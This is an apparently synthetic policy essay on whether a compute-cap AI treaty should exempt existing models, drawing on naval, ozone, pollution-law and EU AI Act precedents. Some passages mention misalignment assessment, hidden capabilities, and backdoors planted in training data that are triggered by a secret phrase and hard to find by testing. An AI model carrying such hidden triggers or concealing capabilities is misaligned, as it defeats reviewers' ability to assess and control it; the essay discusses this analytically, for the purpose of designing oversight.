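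The Japanese battleship Mutsu was the hard case. Hughes's plan let each of the three main powers keep one very modern ship, and Japan's was Mutsu's sister, Nagato. The Japanese delegates argued that Mutsu was already complete. According to the history site Naval Gazing (2018), they pointed out that the navy had commissioned her a few weeks earlier and that schoolchildren's donations had paid for much of her. Old Tokyo's *Imperial Japanese Navy battleship Mutsu, c. 1925* instead describes her as still fitting out when the conference opened, so sources disagree about whether even a battleship of more than 30,000 tons was finished.

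The dispute deadlocked the talks on 30 November. According to the site Navy General Board, which draws on the American diplomatic papers, Hughes, Arthur Balfour for Britain and Kato Tomosaburo for Japan settled it in private meetings in mid-December. Hughes insisted that if Japan kept Mutsu, the other two countries would have to build ships as well. The United States completed two ships that were under construction, Colorado and West Virginia. It chose West Virginia over a sister ship because it had spent the most money on her. Britain, which had no comparable ships under construction, won the right to build two new ones of no more than 35,000 tons each.

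In return, the Americans gave up two older ships and the British four. After the exchange, the American total would rise from 500,650 to 525,850 tons, and the British would fall from 580,450 to 558,950. Keeping one disputed ship had led the conference to allow four more new ones, two of which nobody had started. An exception for one state's unfinished model could well lead each rival to ask for a training run of its own to restore the balance.

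The British also had four enormous ships on order. Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that the government formalised those orders a few weeks before the conference purely to have something to trade, and that the Treasury never meant to pay for them. The conference still counted the four ships among Britain's sacrifices. An AI developer could similarly announce a huge training run it didn't intend to finish, so that its government could offer to cancel it.

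The treaty needed several dates as well as a list. It froze fortifications in parts of the Pacific as they stood at signature, in February 1922. It treated aircraft carriers existing or under construction on 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened, as experimental ships that their owners could replace at any time. The scrapping deadlines ran from entry into force in August 1923, 18 months after signature. The gap is the same as in the A, B, C example, but a navy that hurried to finish another battleship in that time would have gained no right to keep it, because the ship was not on the list.

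Listing exempt models by name is more practical with a high threshold. Diplomats could argue individually over the 30 or so models that may exceed 10^26 FLOP by early 2027, but not over the hundreds that may exceed 10^24. A list of models would also be harder to verify than a list of battleships, because rivals can see and count battleships, while a person could carry a copy of a model's weights in a bag.

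### Training runs in progress at the cutoff

An owner loses less when a treaty stops a training run than when it scraps a half-built ship, because the latest checkpoint of the model still works. If a run is stopped halfway, the lost computation sets the owner back by about seven and a half months, assuming the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that MIRI cites. The real loss is a little larger, because developers usually shrink the weight adjustments near the end of a run, which improves the model, and an interrupted checkpoint has missed that stage. Developers would have a fair case for being allowed a few days to complete it.

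Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the strict approach. A party that discovers a training run above the threshold must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the treaty's technical body approves. The United States and China each have a veto, so either could keep the other's run stopped. The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also requires the party to halt the run.

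Suppose State A has done 4×10^26 of a planned 10^27 FLOP when the treaty takes effect. The draft requires A to stop training but apparently lets it keep and use the checkpoint. A may add up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training if the checkpoint counts as an AI "created" earlier, but otherwise needs approval to add any. The draft also requires states to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they begin, which is impossible for a run already under way. A transitional clause would easily close these gaps, and it is better to add one before a particular company's model depends on the answer.

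The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which governments signed on 16 September of that year, has a clause of this sort. The treaty limited each industrial country's output of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals to a share of its 1986 output. The Soviet Union was still building CFC plants, which a 1986 baseline would have left out. The Los Angeles Times, in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, listed the Soviet right to complete those plants among the treaty's loopholes.

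It was a narrow loophole. Under Article 2(6) of the *Montreal Protocol*, a country could add a new plant's production to its 1986 figure only if the project met all of these conditions:

- The plant was under construction, or the subject of a contract, before 16 September 1987.
- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The builders completed it by 31 December 1990.
- The extra production did not raise the country's annual consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

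The first date was the day of signature, so nobody could order a factory after reading the final text and have it count. The requirement for earlier legislation excluded contracts a government might have arranged during the last months of the talks. The Soviet five-year plan then in force also ended at the end of 1990, which suggests the drafters fitted the clause to known Soviet projects. The Soviet Union, with about 280 million people, had a ceiling of about 140,000 tonnes a year, weighted by harm to the ozone layer.

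The concession had a lasting effect because later cuts were percentages of the same baseline. If a new plant raised a country's 1986 figure from 100 units to 110, the country could produce 110 under the freeze and 55, instead of 50, after a 50% cut. A generous count of existing models could have a similarly lasting effect if a treaty used it to set each state's later allowances.

A similar clause would work for training runs. A developer could continue a run that began before signature if it had filed the run's planned size with its own government some months earlier, ended the run within, say, 90 days of signature, and kept total compute below a fixed ceiling. The deadline matters more for AI than it did for factories, because without one a developer could start a run on the last permitted day and keep adding new chips for years.

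The Washington Naval Treaty let each power convert up to two unfinished hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The nearest equivalent for AI is the provision in the draft by Scher and colleagues that lets the technical body authorise runs above the threshold for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. An interrupted run might continue under that provision. The naval exception backfired because carriers turned out to matter more than battleships, and the AI exception could backfire too, because a general model with some added medical training is still a general model.

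### Preventing a rush

A cutoff date in the past is the most direct way to discourage a rush to train models before the treaty takes effect, but only if developers believe the date will hold. If they expect the leading state to get it moved to the date of signature at the last minute, they will keep training during the talks. Governments would do best to announce the cutoff when the talks begin and refuse to renegotiate it. They would also need to provide for models trained lawfully after the cutoff, such as by licensing them or allowing a period to wind them down. Otherwise, the state with the best recent models would have a strong reason to reject the treaty.

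A standstill starting at signature would require less of the leader. Signatories would promise not to begin or continue any run above the threshold while they waited for ratification, except runs that qualified under the transitional clause. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its object and purpose before ratifying. But a state could argue for years about whether one training run does that, so an explicit promise would be much better.

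The main weakness of a standstill that starts at signature is that it is hard to verify. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives states until 120 days after entry into force to register their large groups of chips. If the treaty entered into force 18 months after signature, the parties would have to rely mostly on their intelligence services for 22 months. The largest known data centre could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP within hours, before anyone outside noticed. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take weeks, which would give rivals a somewhat better chance of detecting it. Requiring states to register their chips at signature would help more than any wording in the standstill.

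A ceiling on exempt models limits the damage if the rush happens anyway. It needs to restrict size as well as number, because a limit on number alone encourages each state to use all its chips for a few enormous runs. Suppose the cutoff is entry into force, but no exempt model may exceed 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of A's largest at signature. A can't use the 18 months to train a larger exempt model. B's largest run reaches the ceiling, and C's reaches 5.6×10^25 FLOP, so A's lead over C falls from 100-fold to about ninefold.

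That outcome would please B and C, but it would also put more very large models in more countries, which the treaty is meant to prevent. A would probably prefer the standstill, which keeps its tenfold lead over B. A negotiator who cares mainly about the danger from the models themselves should also prefer the standstill, if someone can verify compliance.

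## Deciding whether to exempt existing models

Once negotiators can tell existing models from new ones, they have to decide whether to exempt the existing ones from the treaty's rules. The case for a full exemption combines several claims. Developers have already paid for the training, and people now depend on the models. The owners trained them lawfully and expected to keep them. Nobody can recall weights that are already public. The leading states will not sign a treaty that takes their models away, and the models have so far proved safe enough. Most of these claims are at least partly true, but some support a much broader exemption than others.

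### Training costs and users

A model's future usefulness is a better reason to exempt it than its training cost, because withdrawal would destroy that usefulness, while the money is gone whether or not the owner keeps the model. The loss could be larger than in most regulation. The owner of a banned boiler can buy a cleaner one that does the same job, but a developer that withdraws a model above the threshold would not be allowed to train another like it. MIRI wants the threshold to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, and warns that setting the limit too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. Exempting existing models would save some of that value.

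Customers also rely on existing models. If a model were withdrawn, a company that had built its software around it would have to test a replacement and rewrite its prompts. Customers already cope with this when developers retire old models, which happens regularly, but they normally move to a better model, whereas under the treaty they would move to a worse one. A few months' notice would make switching easier but would not prevent the loss of quality. Reliance does not justify exempting unreleased models, which have few or no users.

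### Shavell's test

In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, offers a way to weigh these future costs against the risk. He starts with a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to satisfy the rules at the time. A better and cheaper scrubber then becomes available, and a new factory should install it. If the old factory did the same, it would pay for a whole scrubber, but society would gain only the improvement over the old one, so it may be better to leave the old one in place.

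His model has two periods and works as follows:

1. In the first period, a firm takes a precaution without knowing exactly how much harm its activity could do. The precaution is durable: it keeps working in the second period at no extra cost.
2. By the second period, everyone knows the harm. The regulator finds the best precaution for a newcomer, which is the one that minimises its own cost plus the expected harm that remains.
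3. For the older firm, the regulator compares the expected harm under the old precaution with the cost of the new one plus the harm that would still remain.
4. The regulator exempts the older firm if keeping the old precaution is cheaper, which is the case when:

cost of changing > (old risk − new risk) × harm

In Shavell's example, a firm's old device leaves a 7% chance of an accident that would cost $700,000, so keeping it means $49,000 of expected harm. A new device costs $20,000 and reduces the chance to 5%. Switching costs $20,000 plus $35,000 of remaining expected harm, or $55,000, so the regulator should exempt the firm. If the accident would instead cost $900,000, and the best new device costs $22,000 and reduces the chance to 4%, keeping the old device costs $63,000 and switching costs $58,000, so the firm should switch.

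Further costs can reverse either result. In the second example, if removing the old device costs another $8,000, the firm would spend $30,000 to avoid $27,000 of harm, so the exemption is justified. In the first example, if the old device needs $9,000 of maintenance, switching costs only $11,000 more than keeping it and avoids $14,000 of harm, so the exemption is not justified.

Shavell's argument applies only to durable precautions. Rules about conduct that people can change at any time, such as how often they inspect a tank for leaks, should apply to old and new firms alike. A model's training compute is fixed once the model exists, but its owner can still change who may use it and how the weights are guarded. So even if a model is rightly exempted from the training cap, its owner should still have to follow rules on security and use. Zoning law makes a similar distinction. If a new rule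 requires buildings to stand 50 feet from the road, a house at 30 feet may stay, because moving it would be very expensive. But authorities often require the owners of old property to put up safety fences or connect to the sewer.

The argument also depends on the firm having taken some precaution in the past. Installing a scrubber in an old factory that never had one does as much good as installing one in a new factory, so Shavell would exempt the old factory only if installation there is especially expensive. Developers trained most of today's models when no law limited the size of a training run, so they can't point to past compliance with a weaker limit. Voluntary safety training should count in a model's favour, because it reduces the harm that withdrawing the model would prevent. Otherwise, the owner's case for an exemption depends on how much it would cost to change now.

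### The test applied to State A's model

In the example of the three states, State A's largest model is at fifty times the threshold. Suppose that training cost $1 billion, and that the worst plausible disaster involving the model would cost the world $1 trillion. The other figures in this table are also invented, and cover the rest of the model's useful life:

| Treatment | Cost of changing | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total |
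|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | $0 | 0.5% | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Withdrawal, with users moving to a model below the threshold | $6 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| Continued use, with screened customers and monitoring | $1 billion | 0.2% | $2 billion | $3 billion |

Continued use with limits is better than either full exemption or withdrawal, but a negotiator who asked only whether to exempt or ban the model would miss it. Full exemption is better than withdrawal, which would cost $6 billion to avoid $4 billion of harm. The $1 billion that A's developer spent on training affects neither total.

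Withdrawal is better than full exemption if the chance of disaster under exemption is above 0.7%. Nobody can estimate this probability to within a few tenths of a percentage point, so the test is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

Shavell also assumes a single regulator that counts everyone's costs, but a treaty has no such regulator. A's developers and customers would bear most of the $6 billion cost, while the benefit of avoiding $4 billion in harm would be spread around the world. If A expected to suffer a quarter of any damage, withdrawal would save it $1 billion and cost it nearly $6 billion. The other states would avoid $3 billion in harm at almost no cost to themselves. They could therefore disagree with A about the exemption even if they all agreed on every number in the table.

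### Kaplow's reply

Owners can argue that they trained their models lawfully and expected to keep them. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, calls such arguments circular. People know that legislatures change laws, so an investor can reasonably expect protection from a change only if the law already promises it. For example, a student who chooses medical school accepts the risk that rules on tax, insurance and malpractice will change. AI developers have had some warning, because campaigners have been publishing drafts of compute caps since 2023.

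Louis Kaplow is more concerned about incentives than Shavell is. His *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) treats uncertainty about government policy much like other business risks, which markets usually handle better than government relief does. As Adler summarises the argument in *Legal Transitions*, relief weakens people's incentive to anticipate desirable changes in the law.

Suppose a developer is considering a training run that would cost $1 billion and bring in $1.5 billion, but it sees a 40% chance that a treaty will ban the model before it earns anything. Without an exemption, the expected revenue is 0.6 × $1.5 billion, or $0.9 billion, which is less than the cost, so the developer should cancel the run. If it expects an exemption, the run still looks profitable, and the exemption would add one more model above the threshold.

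Shavell answers that this objection applies mainly where firms pay for whatever harm they cause, or pay a tax on it. Where a regulator sets a standard, a firm must install the scrubber that the rule prescribes, so the prospect of an exemption can't distort its choice. This answer is weak for AI, because developers have chosen the size of their models and training runs themselves, and Shavell acknowledges in a footnote that grandfathering can influence conduct that regulation does not effectively control.

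There is also evidence that firms respond to laws before they pass. Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021) digitised records of almost every US fossil-fuel power plant from 1938 to 1994. They found that the Clean Air Act of 1970 caused large and lasting falls in productivity at coal plants in areas that failed its air standards. Without the early data, they would have substantially underestimated the effect, because utilities had begun to act before the Act passed. The shipyards that laid spare keels in 2015 also acted ahead of a rule, but the exemption led them to work against the rule's purpose.

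Kaplow's objection matters less for models that developers trained before anyone took a treaty seriously, since no clause written now can change the decision to train them, but it matters a lot for runs that developers start during negotiations and for models trained between one reduction of the threshold and the next. Exempting only models trained before a past cutoff date would therefore answer much of the objection. Kaplow said in 2003 that readers had taken his earlier article too absolutely, and that he had sometimes encouraged this by overstating his case.

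Kaplow also argues that analysts should treat gains from legal change the same way as losses. A ban on new models above the threshold would remove future competitors and make the exempt models more valuable. An owner who wants protection from the treaty's costs would struggle to justify keeping this windfall too, and a state could reasonably charge a fee for the exemption.

### Whether past use creates a right

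Some people would say that an owner has a moral right to keep a model, whatever the effect on incentives. Philosophers have debated a similar claim in climate policy. "Grandfathering emission rights" means basing countries' emission targets on their past or present emissions, so countries that polluted more get larger allowances. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, contrasts this with the view that the atmosphere belongs to everyone and each person should get an equal share. He asks whether John Locke's theory of property could justify grandfathering.

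Locke held that a person who works unowned land can acquire a right to it. *Harvesting the flow, without dipping into the stock* (Mevis, 2011) reports a lecture in which Luc Bovens applied this to industrial countries, which invested in carbon-dependent economies much as a farmer invests labour in a field. But Bovens added that, under Locke's conditions, such a claim is just only as long as nobody is harmed, and that people who cite past emissions as a source of rights tend to forget this.

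The political philosopher Carl Knight defends a moderate version of grandfathering that doesn't rely on property. A country with high emissions usually pays more to reach a given low level, because its homes and industries depend on fuel. An extra unit of allowance may therefore do more good there than in a country that never emitted much. Knight also lets other considerations, such as basic needs and ability to pay, affect the final shares. *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, a chapter in a 2017 collection edited by Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha, rejects Bovens's Lockean argument and defends grandfathering on the basis of luck.

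A developer's Lockean claim is better than a polluter's in one way, because the developer made its model, whereas a polluter uses up part of an atmosphere that everyone shares. State A's training run also left State C free to train its own model. But under the treaty, A would keep its model while C promised not to build one, so C could reasonably say that Locke's condition held when A trained the model but fails once the treaty takes effect.

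Knight's reasoning is easier to apply. People in A have organised their work around a very capable model, so losing it would probably hurt them more than people in C are hurt by never having had one. That supports some special treatment for A, but only until people there have adjusted, and C's needs count as well. If C has few doctors, for example, a capable model might do more good there than in A. The argument could then favour sharing access to A's model over letting A keep exclusive access.

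### How exemptions kept old boilers and cars running

Negotiators can draw on decades of data from American pollution law about what happens to exempt equipment. In 1977, Congress created New Source Review, a permit programme that in effect required large new coal boilers to have scrubbers. It exempted existing boilers unless their owners substantially modified them. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, so the exemption was valuable. Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after a normal life of about 30 years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

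Some of those boilers might have lasted that long anyway. To isolate the effect of the exemption, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, adjusting for their characteristics, their location and the other sulphur rules that applied to them. It could also use differences in how the programme treated boilers of different sizes and uses. The published version found that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, the average wait until retirement would be about 62 years with the exemption and 25 without it.

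Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 13% of the year. The published estimate of the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide is up to $2.5 billion a year, but the 2022 draft's estimate was up to $65 billion for 1998 alone. The finding that exemptions prolong use is therefore much more reliable than any figure for the damage.

Studies of other places and periods mostly agree that old plants stay open longer when new rules exempt or favour them. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, by Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, covers coal plants in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012 and finds that plants retired significantly later where the rules favoured old plants more. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) surveys the American research. One study it covers found that environmental rules raised the age of power plants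 by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but that age had little measurable effect on emissions. Another found that utilities cut output at new plants with scrubbers, which were expensive to run, and used their older plants more.

The harm from exempting old cars from emission standards was partly temporary. Stavins reports an analysis by the economist Howard Gruenspecht of the 1981 American standards for new cars. The standards raised the price of new cars and reduced sales by 2% to 5% over five years, so people kept their old cars longer. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years, but by 1990 they were 4.5% below what they would have been without the standards.

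*Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) also finds mixed results for US vehicle emission standards. Pollution per mile from new American cars has fallen by more than 99% since the 1960s, and the standards caused at least half of that decline. But most of the remaining pollution comes from cars more than 10 to 15 years old, which the standards largely exempt. In the paper's model, annual fees based on each car's pollution would bring gains of around $300 billion, mainly by getting old cars off the road. Regulators can thus keep a strict rule for new equipment while using fees to encourage owners to retire old equipment.

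Stavins expects exemptions to do the most damage when equipment lasts a long time and newer versions are much cleaner. Model weights don't wear out. Newer models now replace old ones quickly, but a ban on training above the threshold would prevent most of those replacements. Utilities could still build new boilers if they paid for scrubbers, whereas developers couldn't train new models as large as the exempt ones. Drafters who expect exempt models to disappear on their own could therefore repeat the mistake Congress made with old boilers in 1977. Better algorithms might eventually let smaller models catch up, but drafters can't specify in a treaty when that will happen.

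Shavell thinks that the exemption for power plants should have had a time limit, or that owners should have had to show regularly that it was still justified. An exemption for AI models needs such a limit even more, and a treaty could also offer an expiry date as a concession to lagging states.

Ending an exemption when the owner modifies the equipment is riskier. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found that when American regulators enforced the modification rule more strictly, utilities invested less in vulnerable plants, with no discernible effect on emissions. If any retraining ended a model's exemption, its owner might likewise put off a safety fix.

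### Published weights

The strongest practical argument for an exemption is that governments cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A ban on possession would turn many ordinary users into offenders without removing the models. But this argument applies only to models whose weights have been published, which were three of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI listed in June 2025. It gives no reason to exempt models whose only copies are on a few companies' servers.

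A treaty could tolerate private copies of existing models and still set rules for large commercial services, because private use would be harder to detect. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least six H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities, so a determined owner could keep running the model privately. A company serving it to millions of customers would need far more chips, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

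Drafters would need to limit the exemption to weights that were public before talks began. Otherwise a developer that feared losing its model could publish the weights and claim it was too late to do anything about them.

### The consent of the leading states

A leading state can refuse to sign unless the treaty exempts its models, and a refusal from the United States or China would probably make the treaty fail. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty must accommodate both countries' strategic interests, and they list the loss of the American lead in AI among their agreement's drawbacks.

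Offering the leading states a concession could help persuade them to sign, but they also have other reasons to do so. The treaty would restrain their rivals too, and a government that took the danger seriously would count its own safety as a benefit. Whether a leading state needs a full and permanent exemption depends partly on how much of its advantage the exemption would preserve. States also have a strong incentive to exaggerate their needs in negotiations.

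Stavins's account of why grandfathering is so common in American law suggests that leading states are in a weaker bargaining position than they appear to be. Existing firms support strict rules for newcomers because the rules keep competitors out. Legislators go along with them because factories that haven't been built have no workers or voters to object. In an AI treaty, the newcomers are lagging states, which have governments to represent them. The treaty needs their signatures too, so they can refuse the exemption or demand something in return for it.

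### Whether existing models are safe enough

One sensible reason to treat existing models differently from new ones is that people have already used them. Millions of customers have tried the most popular models without causing a catastrophe. But this reason doesn't apply to existing models that haven't been released, and most customers have used the others only with the developer's safeguards in place, which someone who stole the weights could remove. Better software and more computation at the time of use can also make an old model more capable than it was when the public first tried it.

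In 2025, MIRI, whose main concern was superintelligence, judged that frontier models were not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense", but it was already cautious about the trend. It noted that AI companies could no longer rule out their models substantially helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also thought that models might be able to do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years. If many people had such models, inspectors would find it harder to enforce the treaty's limits on research.

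The judgement is now more than a year old. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the model's safeguards off and nobody defending the network. MIRI could still consider the model safe in its own sense, because the ability to break into networks is not superintelligence. But a negotiator who also worries about attacks on hospitals or power grids can no longer assume that every existing model is safe enough to exempt. The result is more relevant because the safeguards were off, since an exemption would cover the weights themselves and not just the version customers see.

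If an existing model is dangerous just to run, the treaty has to control inference too. The draft by Scher and colleagues already provides some ways to do this. Inspectors in monitored facilities would first check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would then need to know which model was running and for whom.

Training compute can't determine which models need such controls, but it suggests which to examine first. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a blanket exemption would cover both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra took roughly 250 times as much computation to train. Exempting DeepSeek-R1 would mostly permit use that governments can't prevent, because its weights are public. OpenAI still controls access to GPT-6 Astra, so a treaty could make its continued use depend on a review.

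## Licensing existing models after the fact

The published treaty drafts don't set out a procedure for reviewing existing models. But the EU and China have both had to regulate models built before their rules existed, and EU law already contains most of the steps a treaty would need.

### Registration and provisional permission

The owner would first enter the model in the treaty's register and report its training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should give this figure to two significant digits, explain how they reached it, and keep the error within 30%. With that margin, a model reported at between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP could be on either side of a 10^25 threshold. Registration takes little effort, so the treaty should require it for every model that might be above the threshold.

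Negotiators would also have to agree on which computation counts toward the total. Aguirre's running total includes the computation used to train a distilled model's teacher, but the Commission's method leaves it out. A small model distilled from GPT-6 Astra might therefore need a full review under Aguirre's method but no licence under the Commission's.

Reviewers could not examine every registered model at once. If a team of six needed three months for each model, reviewing 100 models within two years would take 13 teams, or 78 specialists. Owners would need provisional permission while they waited, because otherwise customers would lose a service before anyone had found fault with it. Owners could profit from delay under this arrangement, so the permission should have an end date, which reviewers extend only if they caused the delay. Reviewers should start with the models that took the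 most computation to train.

No customers depend on an unreleased model, so it could stay in storage until its review. For released models, developers should have to guard the weights and report incidents from the day of registration. Similarly, under EU law, a developer that disputes that its model poses "systemic risk" must meet the extra obligations for that category while the Commission considers the argument.

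### Evidence and testing

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the records that developers must keep for regulators on a model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Developers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, assess the risks and protect the model from theft. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the law firm Steptoe, developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice put their safety evidence into a single report, which they must submit to regulators and keep up to date.

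An owner might file something like Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Part of it covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic divides its argument into numbered claims, which reviewers can challenge one at a time. It claims, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. It supports its claims with alignment tests, experience with earlier models, and experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but a treaty body should probably not count this as independent evidence because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

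Reviewers can test an existing model directly, which gives them a large advantage over officials who license a planned training run, for which the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark scores. They can run the benchmarks, switch off the safeguards, connect the model to software tools, and fine-tune a copy to see what a hostile user could get out of it. If the model has been released, they can also study misuse reports and the tricks users have found for getting around its safeguards.

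Training records for an existing model may be missing. Most of the staff of Inflection, whose Inflection-2.5 is on Epoch AI's list, moved to Microsoft in 2024, so Inflection would now have to reconstruct what they did. Without the records, reviewers can't check what dangerous material the training data contained. Testing can partly make up for this, because questioning will often show that a model can explain how to culture a pathogen. Testing is much less likely to find a hidden behaviour that was deliberately planted in the data and is triggered only by a secret phrase. Reviewers should normally respond to missing records with more testing rather than automatic refusal, unless the owner discarded the records after treaty talks began.

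Refusing a license does more harm when a model is widely deployed, because it hurts customers as well as the owner. Open-weight models are even harder to license. Reviewers can easily test them, but the developer can't promise how other people will use them, and users can strip out the safeguards. Refusing a license for an open-weight model would in practice affect only large commercial services, so it would be more sensible to license the companies that run those services, and to judge the model as it behaves without safeguards.

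No amount of testing can prove that a model is safe, because changing the wording of a prompt can change its score considerably and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. It also reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model's failure in these tests is more informative than its success. A model that can't do a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

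Test results are better grounds for approving weak models than for refusing strong ones. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, reviewers could probably approve many of the older models on test results alone and spend most of their time on the few near the frontier.

### Decision, appeal and failure

The EU's procedure for disputing a systemic-risk classification would be a good template for the licensing decision. The developer has to show that its model, despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, is not among the most advanced. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it must send the developer a draft decision, give it access to the file, and let it respond. The final decision must include reasons. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision. When the Commission has classified a model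 on its own initiative, the developer may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

The power to reverse an approval is especially useful for existing models, since someone may find a dangerous new use for an old model years after its review. But a treaty should treat safeguards differently than the EU procedure does. The Commission won't remove a model from the systemic-risk category because of its safeguards, on the reasonable view that the developer still has a risk to manage. Licensing reviewers need to know how well the owner manages that risk, so they should count safeguards if the owner controls the weights.

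Appeals against a licence refusal should go to people who took no part in the original decision. Drafters would have to say whether the owner may keep using the model during the appeal. If appeals always suspended the refusal, every owner would appeal, but if they never did, a mistaken refusal could permanently drive away customers. The treaty could let reviewers decide case by case, ordering an immediate stop only if they had found an urgent danger.

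The owner of a model that failed could try to correct the fault before having to withdraw it. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave room for a fair amount of safety training. If that didn't work, customers would get notice and the owner would then put the weights into sealed storage. Storage is better than deletion while an appeal is possible, and inspectors could not prove that an owner had deleted every copy.

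Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its rules by evaluating models, asking a developer to recall one from the market, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A treaty body that refused a license would have to rely on the owner's home state to enforce the refusal.

### The EU's two-year delay

Article 111(3) of the EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models released on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and gives them until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several other deadlines, but not this one. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* has the same wording for paragraph 3 as the older version in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111 AI Systems Already Placed on the Market*. The same article treats other old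 systems quite differently:

| Already on the market | Rule after the July 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic media, released before 2 August 2026 | Comply with the duty to mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems released before the high-risk rules apply | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
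| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Comply by 2 August 2030 |

Only the third row is a lasting exemption. An old hiring tool could stay outside the rules indefinitely if nobody changed its design much. Article 111(3) only delays the rules for old general-purpose models, which will eventually face the same obligations as new ones, whether or not anyone modifies them. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption for high-risk systems by legal certainty and the need to avoid disrupting the market. The 2026 amendment tied the cutoff for these systems, previously 2 August 2026, to the start of the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Most systems released in the meantime will therefore be exempt too.

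The cutoff for general-purpose models depends on the release date, so OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, came five days too late to qualify for the delay, unless it counts as a later version of an older model. The Commission told developers who had trained a model but not yet released it to contact regulators if they expected trouble complying. It also promised "particular consideration" to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk. This is nearly the reverse of grandfathering, because it offers some leniency to newcomers. A treaty could similarly give developers in lagging states more help with the paperwork.

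The guidelines also deal with work that developers can no longer do. Developers of old models need not retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" material, in any of these cases:

- They cannot do so for things they did in the past.
- Some information about the training data is unavailable.
- Recovering the information would be a disproportionate burden.

The developer must disclose and justify each case in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training data. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final guidelines with the consultation draft and finds the final text more explicit about what developers of old models must do. The wording is still a little loose, since it excuses retraining when what is missing may be a data record. The excuse concerns training data and copyright, and there is no similar one for skipping risk assessment or security. The guidelines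 are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A treaty could copy the excuse for missing data records, but it should not extend it to the fingerprint or the safety tests.

Two years may be long enough for the delay to work like an exemption. Many models released before August 2025 will have left the market by the deadline, and their developers will have sold them for most of their commercial lives without meeting the new obligations. Under a treaty that banned replacements, owners would keep old models much longer, so a deadline would have more effect, but each year of delay would also be more valuable to them. There is no record of compliance yet, because the EU deadline is eight months away.

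The EU procedure also lets a developer release a model, or continue to offer an old one, without a licence from the Commission, which can only step in afterwards. Owners would have to do more under a treaty that required approval, and its reviewers would have to decide on every model.

### China's clearance before public release

China gave developers no such delay. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires the provider of a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so a company may still develop a model and use it internally without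 completing these steps.

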